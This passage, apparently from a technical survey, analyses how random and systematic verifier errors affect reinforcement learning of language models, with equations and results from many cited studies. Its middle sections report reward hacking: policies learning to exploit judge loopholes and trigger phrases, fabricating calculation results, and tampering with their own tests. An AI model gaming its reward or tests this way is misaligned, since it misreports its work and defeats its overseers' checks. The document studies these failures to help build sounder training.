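| 5% false positives | 0.95 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 5% false negatives | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| 10% of all verdicts flipped | 0.80 | 15 | 1.6 | 15 |
| 40% of all verdicts flipped | 0.20 | 607 | 25 | 607 |
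| The rule-based checker above | 0.90 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 13 |
| The language-model verifier above | 0.50 | 90 | 3.8 | 56 |

At a pass rate of one half, symmetric flips multiply the number of episodes needed by exactly $1/J^2$. This is consistent with the doubling of steps at $J = 0.5$. Reaching the same point takes twice as many steps, and each step needs twice as many episodes to keep the accumulated noise the same, so training needs four times as many episodes in all.

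When the pass rate is not close to one half, $J$ alone is a poor guide to how much harm the errors do. If 1,000 attempts at a hard problem contain ten right answers, a 5% false positive rate adds about 50 false passes to the ten real ones, while a 5% false negative rate removes only 0.5 real passes on average. False positives do more harm than false negatives at the same rate whenever the pass rate is below one half, and less when it is above.

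This may explain why two studies disagree about which error is worse, though neither tested the explanation. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, false positives did more harm at $J=0.3$. At the starting pass rate of 12.8%, the formula gives 19 times as many episodes with their false positives and 3.7 times as many with their false negatives. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, presented at ICML 2026, found that false negatives degraded performance faster. It trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, and such models probably solve many of these problems more often than not.

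The table's figures apply when errors occur independently in each verdict. Sometimes one fault affects a whole group, for example when a wrong entry in the answer key reverses the verdict on every attempt at a problem. This reverses the sign of every advantage in the group. If it happens at random to 10% of groups, training needs about $1/J^2$, or 1.6, times as many samples at every pass rate. With independent flips, it needs 15 times as many at a pass rate of 1%.

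The difference comes from zero-variance groups. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, flipping the whole group leaves eight equal rewards and no gradient. Flipping each verdict independently with 10% probability turns at least one failure into a pass 57% of the time. GRPO then gives a lone false pass an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone real success would get.

### What the experiments found

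In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with PPO and reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, so $J$ was 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared to 75.9% with correct rewards. When they reversed half the rewards, the model didn't learn.

This is less surprising given another of their runs, in which they rewarded the model just for using phrases typical of reasoning, such as "first, I need to", without checking any answers. Its accuracy still peaked above 70%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require information about correctness, so the model could improve even when many verdicts were wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were flipped, where a $J$ of 0.4 predicts only slower learning.

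Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared different ways of distributing the errors. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, sampling a group of 16 attempts at each. The reward was the share of a problem's three unit tests that an attempt passed. When they flipped the results of entire groups at rates up to 20%, the average of two late evaluations stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% reached without errors. At 30%, it was about two points below that score. At 40%, the runs' best scores averaged eight points below the best scores of runs without errors.

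These small losses are uncertain because there were only 90 validation problems and three to six runs per setting. At a flip rate of 20%, the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Flipping 10% of the results independently did more harm, as the episode arithmetic would suggest. The table shows each policy's best validation reward, in percent:

| What the 10% flips hit | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
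|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| All tests, for every attempt in a group | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| One test, for every attempt in a group | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| All tests, for single attempts | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| Single results | 85.4 | 87.5 |

Most of the noisy-training entries come from one or two runs, but group errors and single errors rank in the same order for both models.

Plesner and colleagues also let whole-group false positives and false negatives occur independently. If only the false negative occurs, every attempt is marked as failing, and if only the false positive occurs, every attempt is marked as passing. In both cases the group provides no training signal. The signal reverses only when both errors occur. With a false negative rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 5%, half the groups are therefore useless but only 2.5% are misleading. The one run with these rates reached 89.6%.

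El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses. They flipped each verdict independently and trained with Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They sampled five attempts per prompt and trained for ten epochs, and every figure comes from a single run. The table gives accuracies as percentages. The $J = 0.7$ setting has 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, and the $J = 0.3$ setting has 30% and 40%. The corrected columns show the same settings with a correction that uses the known error rates.

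| Policy and benchmark | Clean | $J=0.7$ | $J=0.7$, corrected | $J=0.3$ | $J=0.3$, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 62.2 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9 | 39.7 | 43.3 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8 | 51.0 | 51.7 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2 | 39.5 | 45.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |

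At $J = 0.3$, the loss ranges from 0.2 points for one model to 27 for another, a spread that no formula using only $J$ and the pass rate would predict.

### Why the losses differ so much

The studies disagree partly because they distributed errors differently. Lv and colleagues flipped all the verdicts on a question together, Plesner and colleagues mostly flipped all the verdicts in a group together, and El Mansouri and colleagues flipped verdicts individually. Individual flips are the most harmful kind of noise except when pass rates are near one half.

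Accuracy under noise also depends on clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO normally place on how far one batch can push the probability of a token. El Mansouri and colleagues removed clipping from their method. When they restored it in a short test of 50 steps with Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy under noise rose from 51.3% to 57.0% at $J=0.7$ and from 41.8% to 48.5% at $J=0.3$. In Rad and colleagues' theory, clipping makes no difference when steps are small enough. With the larger steps used in practice, it presumably keeps a few false verdicts from moving the policy too far.

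Gupta and Joshi point to two more differences, the fixed training budget and the KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty matters in principle because random errors weaken the reward but not the penalty. As explained earlier, the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, and random errors reduce this factor to $e^{J/\beta}$. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the starting pass rate is 10%, the final pass rate is 99.96% with perfect verdicts but 69% at $J = 0.3$, however long training lasts.

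This is unlikely to explain the losses in the table, though. El Mansouri and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$, so at $J = 0.3$ the odds would still rise by a factor of about $10^{13}$. A limited budget, noisy updates and the missing clipping are more plausible causes.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computation can make up for bad verdicts. Increasing the number of attempts per prompt gave sharply diminishing returns, and the gap in validation accuracy persisted. This is evidence against treating verifier quality and computation as interchangeable in practice, but it doesn't quite refute "rate, not fate", because that theory concerns pass rates on the training prompts after as many updates as necessary. Extra attempts reduce the noise within each prompt but add no new prompts or updates.

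### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows both error rates, a *backward correction* removes the bias from the reward:

$$
\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{J} .
$$

If 40% of verdicts are flipped at random, scoring a pass as $+3$ and a fail as $-2$ corrects for the errors on average. A right answer passes 60% of the time, so its average score is $0.6 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 2 = 1$. A wrong answer passes 40% of the time, so its average score is $0.4 \times 3 - 0.6 \times 2 = 0$. The expected gradient is therefore the same as with perfect verdicts that score right answers 1 and wrong answers 0.

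GRPO's normalization cancels this correction if the correction is applied first. There are only two possible rewards, and subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same two advantages whatever the rewards are, as long as a pass scores higher than a fail. The correction must therefore come after normalization, or the normalization must change. El Mansouri and colleagues changed the normalization, replacing the standard deviation of the noisy verdicts with an estimate of the true standard deviation.

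Their GRPO results provide an unintended check on the reliability of these comparisons. In three tests, they also applied the correction before ordinary normalization, which by their own argument should have made no difference. Accuracy changed by −0.3, +0.8 and −3.7 points. They attribute the drop to the missing variance adjustment, but the advantages were mathematically identical, so the cause must be chance or some other difference between the runs. The full correction gained 2.2 to 2.8 points in the same tests, less than the 3.7-point drop.

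The evidence for Dr. GRPO is more consistent. Correction helped in 27 of 28 comparisons with artificial noise, and the exception was a short run with very tight clipping. But with a single pair of error rates for all prompts, the correction only multiplies every advantage by $1/J$, because subtracting the group mean from $\hat r$ gives $(\tilde r - \text{mean})/J$, and it doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong. Optimizers in the Adam family largely cancel a constant factor, so the main remaining effect is to weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. A developer could probably get a similar result by lowering the penalty directly. One corrected model, Llama-3.2-1B at $J = 0.7$, beat its own clean baseline by more than five points, which suggests that the original settings weren't ideal or that the runs vary a lot.

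The case for correction is stronger when error rates differ between prompts. If a checker has a $J$ of 0.9 on algebra and 0.3 on geometry, uncorrected training gives geometry a third of the weight it should have relative to algebra. Dividing by each subject's own $J$ corrects this.

The correction never reduces the number of episodes needed, because it multiplies signal and noise by the same factor. The corrected rewards become very large as $J$ shrinks. At $J = 0.02$, with 49% of verdicts flipped, a pass receives a reward of +25.5 and a fail receives −24.5.

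Estimating the error rates also takes more labeled outputs as $J$ shrinks. By El Mansouri and colleagues' bound, estimating the scale to within 10% with 95% confidence takes about 1,100 correct and 1,100 incorrect outputs with trusted labels at $J = 0.9$, 3,500 of each at $J = 0.5$, and 22,000 of each at $J = 0.2$. If $J is so close to zero that the estimate has the wrong sign, the correction reverses the training signal. The labeled outputs should also resemble what the policy writes. El Mansouri and colleagues made their incorrect outputs by altering numbers in correct solutions and planting bugs in correct programs, and a verifier may catch these mistakes more or less often than it catches the policy's own.

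Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, studied the backward correction and an alternative, the *forward correction*, which needs only the false negative rate. Instead of reconstructing the true reward, it weights the episodes so that the expected update points the right way. A weight of $\rho^-$ for a pass and $\rho^- - 1$ for a fail does this. The average weight of a right answer is then

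$$
(1-\rho^-)\,\rho^- + \rho^-(\rho^- - 1) = 0,
$$

while that of a wrong answer is $-J$. On average, the update therefore only pushes the policy away from wrong answers, which raises the probability of right ones. Nothing is divided by $J$, so the weights stay between −1 and 1. The expected gradient remains $J$ times its clean length. Cai and colleagues found that both corrections improved on uncorrected training and that the forward version converged faster and remained stable under heavier noise.

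The false negative rate is also easier to estimate than the false positive rate for a rule-based checker that rarely accepts wrong answers. Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck some of the answers the rules had rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of the rejections was enough, and with real verifiers the corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule-based reward alone. They also describe a case where the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. The wrong reference answers in that case came from the model's own mistakes, so the errors depended on the question and the answer and were not random.

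### Random rewards

A judge that ignores the output and tosses a coin has a $J$ of 0. The expected gradient is then zero, so training should produce only drift. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, 50% error rates changed the share of solved problems by only 0.6 points, as predicted.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which training with random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo2 models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse. Qwen's gain from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent set of competition problems.

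One possible cause is that another part of the reward still carries information. When Plesner and colleagues flipped the verdicts in half of all groups, Qwen3-8B's best score still averaged 60%, up from 49% before training. They had not changed the 0.25 penalty for answers without a properly marked code block, so the total reward still carried information about format. A purely random reward carries no such information, and researchers have proposed three other explanations for the Qwen result.

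The first explanation is that clipping introduces a bias. PPO and GRPO stop reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set proportion within a batch, often 20%. A token that starts at 10% reaches this limit at 12%, but one that starts at 90% never reaches it, because no probability can exceed 100%. Beyond the limit, episodes with lucky rewards no longer raise the rare token's probability, while unlucky ones still lower it. Random rewards then tend to favor whatever the model already writes most often. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in a style resembling computer code, and if this explanation is right, training strengthened that useful habit. Other models may not have had a habit as useful.

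The second explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the model couldn't have memorized, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Contamination fits the fact that the effect disappeared on AIME 2025, but it doesn't explain how a random reward would bring out memorized answers.

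*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues for a third explanation, the strength of the starting model. It finds the clipping bias too small to provide a learning signal and reports gains from random rewards on models outside the Qwen family. In its account, clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is, and whether this helps depends on how strong the model was before training. It acknowledges possible contamination between the training and test parts of the MATH dataset but argues that its own training data doesn't overlap with the data used to train Qwen2.5-Math.

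*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that the starting model and the prompt both matter. When two versions of OLMo-2 were trained on identical outputs with identical random rewards, one changed more than the other. When the experimenters replaced the math problems with random tokens, the results of training differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a math problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The prompt can evidently elicit useful behavior that random updates sometimes reinforce.

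These accounts could all be partly right, since the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. Whatever the mechanism, it makes the evidence on noisy verdicts harder to interpret. If a model gains 21 points from rewards assigned by coin toss, a similar gain from a judge with a $J$ of 0.2 is weak evidence that the judge's verdicts helped. Only a control run with random rewards can show whether they did.

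## Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Suppose a judge approves any report that contains a table, whether or not the report is correct. Every incorrect report that passes then contains a table, and training makes tables more common. Researchers call such an error *systematic* because it depends on a feature of the output that the policy can learn to produce or avoid.

### How a feature takes over

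Write the judge's verdict as the correct verdict plus an error, $\tilde r = r^* + e(y)$, where $e(y)$ is 1 for a false pass, −1 for a false fail and 0 otherwise. The score-function identity applies to both parts, so

$$
\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\,s] = \nabla_\theta\, p + \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[e(y)],
$$

where $s$ is the score and $p$ the true pass rate. With random errors, the second term is a multiple of the first, so only the gradient's length changes. When the error follows a feature, the second term has a direction of its own, toward false passes and away from false fails. Averaging over more episodes only estimates that direction more precisely.

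To see how fast a feature spreads, let $f$ be the share of outputs that show it, and let $a$ be its reward advantage, the average reward with the feature minus the average without. If one parameter $\theta$ sets the log-odds of the feature, the expected reward $V$ changes at the rate

$$
\frac{dV}{d\theta} = f(1-f)\,a .
$$

For a rare feature this is about $f \times a$. With learning rate $\eta$ and exact gradients, the feature's frequency then grows as

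$$
\frac{df}{dt} = \eta\, a\,\big[f(1-f)\big]^2 .
$$

While $f$ is small, the growth is proportional to $f^2$, and the feature takes roughly $1/(\eta a f)$ to become common. If $a$ stays constant, a feature that starts at 0.1% takes about nine times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%.

If the policy never produces a feature ($f = 0$), the gradient is zero, however much the judge would reward that feature. Even at a frequency of one in a million, the feature has only a 7% chance of appearing in 76,800 episodes, and one appearance would barely change the policy.

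The advantage $a$ depends on the alternatives. Let $p_1$ be the true pass rate of outputs with the feature and $p_0$ that of outputs without it. If the judge passes a share $h$ of the wrong outputs that show the feature and makes no other errors, then

$$
a = p_1 + (1-p_1)\,h - p_0 .
$$

The feature is most valuable on hard prompts, where $p_0$ is low. It is also more valuable if it tends to accompany correct answers, because a high $p_1$ raises $a$.

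If the judge passes every output with the feature ($h = 1$) and the policy comes to produce only such outputs, all rewards are equal and the gradient vanishes. The true pass rate then stays near $p_1$. This is a plateau if outputs with the feature are often right, and a collapse if they are nearly always wrong.

### Injected errors in arithmetic

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced these outcomes deliberately. They trained two models to add and subtract several decimal numbers, a task on which both began at about 20% and a correct verifier took them to around 90%. They then built particular errors into the verifier. The table gives the true success rate per attempt after training, in percent:

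| What the verifier gets wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Fails right answers that use a common notation | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Fails right answers that lack that notation | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing a word that fits correct work | 64.3 | 54.3 |
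| Passes any answer containing a word that goes with failed work | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic false negatives behaved much like random noise. The policy can escape them by changing its notation, and it still gets a reward only for correct answers. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy rose after a delay. The policy has no such escape if the verifier rejects every answer to a class of questions, because those questions then provide no signal.

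When the verifier accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 updates and learning stalled. The two trigger words had different effects because the policy learned the whole style of answer that each word belonged to. One style still contained careful arithmetic, while in the other the policy pretended to run a calculation and made up the result.

The initial false positive rate didn't predict the outcome. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, so that it accepted errors in only one direction. This lowered the initial false positive rate but made the outcome worse, especially for OLMo.

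To find out what did predict the outcome, they trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. For each phrase they measured its initial frequency and its *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that a correct verifier would give to outputs containing it. Four of these runs show the pattern:

| Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
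|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

Frequent phrases that accompanied wrong answers caused collapse, and phrases that accompanied right answers caused plateaus. The third phrase did almost no harm, although the verifier passed every answer that contained it. As the policy learned to answer correctly, this learning made the phrase rarer before the false passes could make it common. All the phrases had starting frequencies between 5% and 15%, so the experiment provides little evidence about much rarer triggers.

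An instruction-tuned model never wrote the word that had caused the collapse, and it trained as if the verifier were correct. The base models also did not learn to use the word when it triggered the verifier's error only half the time. This may be because, by the formula for $a$ with $p_1$ near 0 and $h = 0.5$, the word's advantage turns negative once the policy correctly solves more than half the problems.

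### Predicting which flaw a policy finds

These errors were artificial, but language-model judges have similar flaws. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied 14 kinds of non-answer that such judges sometimes accept in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each kind and how often the judge accepted it. They call the product of these two rates, scaled to the number of responses per update, that kind's *exposure*. Exposure is nearly the same as $f \times a$ on hard problems, where honest attempts seldom pass.

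In 12 of 36 training runs, the policy learned to exploit the judge. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest acceptance rate in 6 and the highest frequency in 2. The time until exploitation began was almost exactly inversely proportional to exposure, as the approximation $1/(\eta a f)$ implies. By that point, each pattern had received between 234 and 804 rewards.

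All 12 runs used hard problems. On easy problems, a false pass is one of many passes in its group, so GRPO gives it a smaller advantage. The advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems.

Exposure predicts only which pattern comes first. Once that pattern fills most of a group, another can spread only if the judge accepts it more often than the first. In several runs, such a pattern later replaced it.

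Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns in the policy through fine-tuning, because the original 1.5-billion-parameter model almost never produced them. One policy without planted patterns produced them only five times in 76,800 responses and never exploited the judge. Developers can plant such behavior by accident. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models could tamper with their own tests. Six models first imitated example solutions, 1.2% of which contained tampering. Two of the six models began tampering within 100 updates, and their true performance collapsed.

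A feature can also become common because it tends to appear in good answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus to a rubric judge's score when an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as a certain tone or format. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between updates 68 and 478. It generally learned sooner when, early in training, the feature had appeared more often in successful answers than in failed ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features in the other two settings were too rare for the model to find. This evidence is weaker than that from the exposure experiments because it comes from one model and only six cases of exploitation.

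### Leaky tests that did little harm

A verifier can make many systematic errors without giving the policy anything useful to learn. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared two sets of tests for the same 250 Python tasks. The original set has about three tests per task and passes some wrong programs every time they appear. The other has about 105 per task. Zhang preregistered the main analysis and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each set, with five runs of 400 updates.

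The model trained on the leaky tests earned 8.4 points more training reward. On held-out tasks, graded with the larger test sets, it scored only 0.2 points lower. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the held-out gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set beforehand.

A detailed audit found that 48% of the false passes went to programs that were actually wrong. Most of the rest reflected faults in the larger test set or disputable requirements. But false passes didn't grow as a share of all passes during training, or in 800-update runs with two other models.

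Much of this follows from how advantages are calculated. A correct program also passes the leaky tests, so a wrong program that passes them scores no higher than a correct one. The wrong programs also shared no obvious trick that would work across tasks. In the task with the most persistent false passes, the audit confirmed 55 wrong programs, all different. Untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, so the tests mostly rewarded existing errors.

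In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every pass was false, so wrong programs got the whole advantage. Zhang's result doesn't rule out that a larger model or a longer run could learn more from such groups. On held-out tasks that also had leaky tests, the model trained on leaky tests did 1.6 points worse, but a second model family showed the opposite pattern.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

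An answer key can contain the same mistakes that the policy tends to make. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, built such a key from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own wrong answers and trained the same model on it. Earlier experiments with a similar key had reported surprisingly small losses in performance, but Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers in that earlier key were right.

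With those removed, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, by 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and by 9.8 points when all of them were wrong. Training on entirely wrong labels helped no more than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required format. When the model had several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

The policy's average reward was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with correct ones, because it already gave many of the wrong answers that the labels reward. In the formula, $f$ was high from the start. But each label rewards one wrong answer to one question, and no single feature earns a reward on every question. This probably explains why accuracy fell gradually rather than collapsing.

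Noise correction failed on these labels even with the true error rates. On a mislabeled question, the verifier fails every right answer and passes some wrong ones, so $J$ is negative there even if it is positive on average. A correction based on the average rates therefore still pushes the policy toward wrong answers on that question. With half the labels wrong, four other variants of the training algorithm did no better than noise correction, and all five methods trailed ordinary GRPO trained on correct labels by 3.1 to 7.3 points.

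Errors in labels written by people caused similar losses. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples for translating questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original labels than when trained on the corrected ones.

### Rewards from the model's own beliefs

Some methods use no answer key and instead reward an output for agreeing with the model itself. In *majority voting*, the policy answers a question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1.

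*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) proves that training a model to agree with its own majority answer converges to always giving the initial majority answer, provided that this answer stays the majority and every update makes it more likely. If each round fully optimizes the reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the previous policy, the odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ every round. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 40% reaches 64%, 83% and 93% in three rounds, whether it is right or wrong. Real updates are smaller but go in the same direction.

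Rewarding agreement with the majority answer can still help at first. Gupta and Joshi cite a case where only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Wrong answers were so scattered that few matched a wrong majority, and most rightly got 0. That protection disappears as the policy's answers become more uniform. In one run they describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 updates, while the reward kept rising.

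He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with majority voting and four rewards based on the model's confidence. At first, majority voting on a 1.7-billion-parameter model worked as well as training on correct answers. Nearly every setting they tried eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 updates. Some confidence rewards also introduced their own errors. One favored very short answers, and two favored repetition.

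They then trained the model separately on 25 individual problems, using one of the confidence rewards. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in its original answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. In the other three, it changed whether the answer was correct.

How soon training collapses depends on the starting model and the amount of data. The base Llama-3.1-8B model collapsed by update 40, and the base Qwen2.5-1.5B model by update 200. Training stayed stable for 600 updates with 128 or fewer problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Small sets changed the policy less. Training on 32 problems improved accuracy on other benchmarks even when nearly all the majority answers were wrong.

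Training can make a model unable to solve some problems without lowering its average accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report a study of three models in which majority-vote training made 21.6% of problems unsolvable and only 0.7% newly solvable, while single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose.

A model can grade itself more reliably when checking is easier than solving. He et al. had models combine given numbers to reach a target and then check their own arithmetic. The share of correct verdicts fell at first, as the policy began to exploit the checks, but then recovered, and true performance kept improving. The weaker base model did this with only one of two checking prompts, while an instruction-tuned version did it with both.

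### Why the error rate is a poor guide

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that the policy can learn to trigger cause training to plateau or collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at first. Systematic errors that the policy can't trigger gradually reduce accuracy or do little harm. This distinction also resolves an apparent contradiction between findings that an imperfect verifier is good enough and findings that noisy data is destructive, because the studies tested different kinds of error.

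The judge's error rate still matters to some extent. In one cited study, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But a fixed test set can't show how accurate a judge will be on the outputs that training produces. Among the rubric criteria that a weak judge newly credited in medical answers, the share it credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training.

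The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from a single run or from one policy paired with one judge. Only seven studies tested a defense against exploitable false positives during training. No general theory of exploitable errors exists for group-based methods such as GRPO. The growth equation for a single feature leaves out shared parameters, competition between features and changes in $a$ as the policy improves.

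## Judgments that arrive late

A coding agent may take 60 steps to fix a bug before a test suite passes or fails the result at the end of the episode. That one pass or fail has to serve as the signal for all 60 steps. The fix may also cause a crash that nobody notices for three weeks, by which time training has probably changed the policy.

### One decision out of a hundred

Suppose an episode consists of $T$ independent choices between two options. The policy picks each option half the time, and only the first choice determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. Each choice has its own parameter, and with logistic parameterization its score is +0.5 for one option and −0.5 for the other. With the mean reward as the baseline, the advantage is also +0.5 or −0.5.

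For the first choice, the advantage and the score always have the same sign, so every episode contributes exactly 0.25, the true gradient. For each later choice the signs agree only half the time, so the contribution is +0.25 or −0.25 at random, although the true gradient is zero. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

$$
\frac{0.25^2}{(T-1)\times 0.25^2} = \frac{1}{T-1}.
$$

With 100 choices, it takes about 99 episodes to detect the gradient's direction, even though the judge makes no mistakes and the policy succeeds half the time. The number is the same if all the choices share one parameter, because the 99 irrelevant choices then add noise to the signal from the one that matters.

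Simulation researchers have long known that this noise grows with the length of a run. In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning of Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Weak Derivatives*, Krishnamurthy and Vázquez Abad (2018) report that the variance of the score-function estimate is $O(n)$ for $n$ steps of a Markov process, but $O(1)$ with weak derivatives, another name for the measure-valued gradients described earlier. They studied a system that learns from one continuous run, and they add that the score function works extremely well when each update uses independent runs. Language model training uses independent episodes, so the growth stops at the end of each episode, but episodes have become long. According to Zhang's (2026) survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, typical software-repair tasks take 20 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens.

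According to the survey, however, no universal multiplier converts episode length into variance, because the variance also depends on the baseline, on which episodes the policy produces and on how the scores of different actions vary together. If all the choices in the example shared one parameter and the reward were the fraction of choices that came out right, every choice would provide evidence about the same parameter. The noise-to-signal ratio would then be $2(1-1/T)$, which stays below 2 however long the episode is. If the reward instead required every choice to be right, successes would become exponentially rare, as on the long tasks discussed earlier. Elsewhere Zhang estimates that the ratio is roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one, which is about right for an episode with a single decisive choice but not in general.

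If rewards arrive throughout an episode, the estimator can easily remove some of the noise by crediting each action only with the rewards that follow it, since an action can't affect earlier ones. Baxter and Bartlett trace this simplification to Williams and note that it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. If each of 100 choices earned its own reward immediately, this simplification would remove about half the noise. With a single reward at the end, it removes none, because every action comes before the reward.

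Baxter and Bartlett reduce the variance further with a discount $\beta$ between 0 and 1. An action taken $k$ steps before a reward gets credit for $\beta^k$ of it, so effects many steps later contribute little to the estimate. The resulting bias is small if $1/(1-\beta)$ exceeds the system's mixing time, which is roughly how long its earlier states keep influencing its current state.

Suppose $\beta = 0.9$ and the reward follows the last of the 100 choices. If the last choice is decisive, discounting cuts the number of episodes needed from 99 to about 4. If the first choice is decisive, its credit shrinks to 0.003% of the reward, and the number of episodes needed rises to about six billion. Discounting is therefore poorly suited to agents whose first plan determines everything that follows, and training on a single final verdict typically uses no discount.

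### Predicting the verdict along the way

A critic can remove the noise from irrelevant choices by updating its prediction during the episode. In the example, a perfect critic predicts 0.5 before the first choice and either 1 or 0 after it. Every later choice then has an advantage of zero, so a single episode gives the exact gradient. A critic with random errors of about 0.1 would still reduce the number of episodes needed from 99 to about 4.

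GRPO's baseline, by contrast, stays at its starting value for the whole episode. In *From Outcomes to Actions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects an agent that answers questions by searching. A successful search makes the agent much more likely to answer correctly, and a failed one makes it much less likely. The squared gap between the agent's actual chance of success and the fixed baseline could become large as they allowed more turns. They argue that in extreme cases a fixed baseline leaves more noise than no baseline.

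*Temporal-difference* methods use the critic as more than a baseline, so its errors can bias the gradient. They credit each step with the change in the critic's prediction:

$$
\delta_t = V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t).
$$

Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened before step $t$, $V(h_t)$ is the predicted reward, and $\delta_t = V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$ is the change in that prediction over step $t$. After the last step, the actual reward $r$ replaces the next prediction. PPO usually gives step $t$ the credit $\delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$, where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel and leave $r - V(h_t)$, the unbiased advantage estimate. At $\lambda = 0$ the credit is just $\delta_t$.

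A low $\lambda$ is dangerous when the critic is untrained. Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 at every point of the 100-choice episode. At $\lambda = 1$ this is the same as using the mean reward, so training needs 99 episodes. At $\lambda = 0$ the last choice gets all the credit and the first 99 get none. The expected gradient is then zero, and more episodes don't help until the critic improves.

The critic usually learns from its own later predictions, which carries information about the reward backward through the episode. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed to correct the bias in these predictions can grow exponentially with the delay. Venkatraman and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ in all their experiments and advise against lower values for language models.

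### Moving the reward to an earlier step

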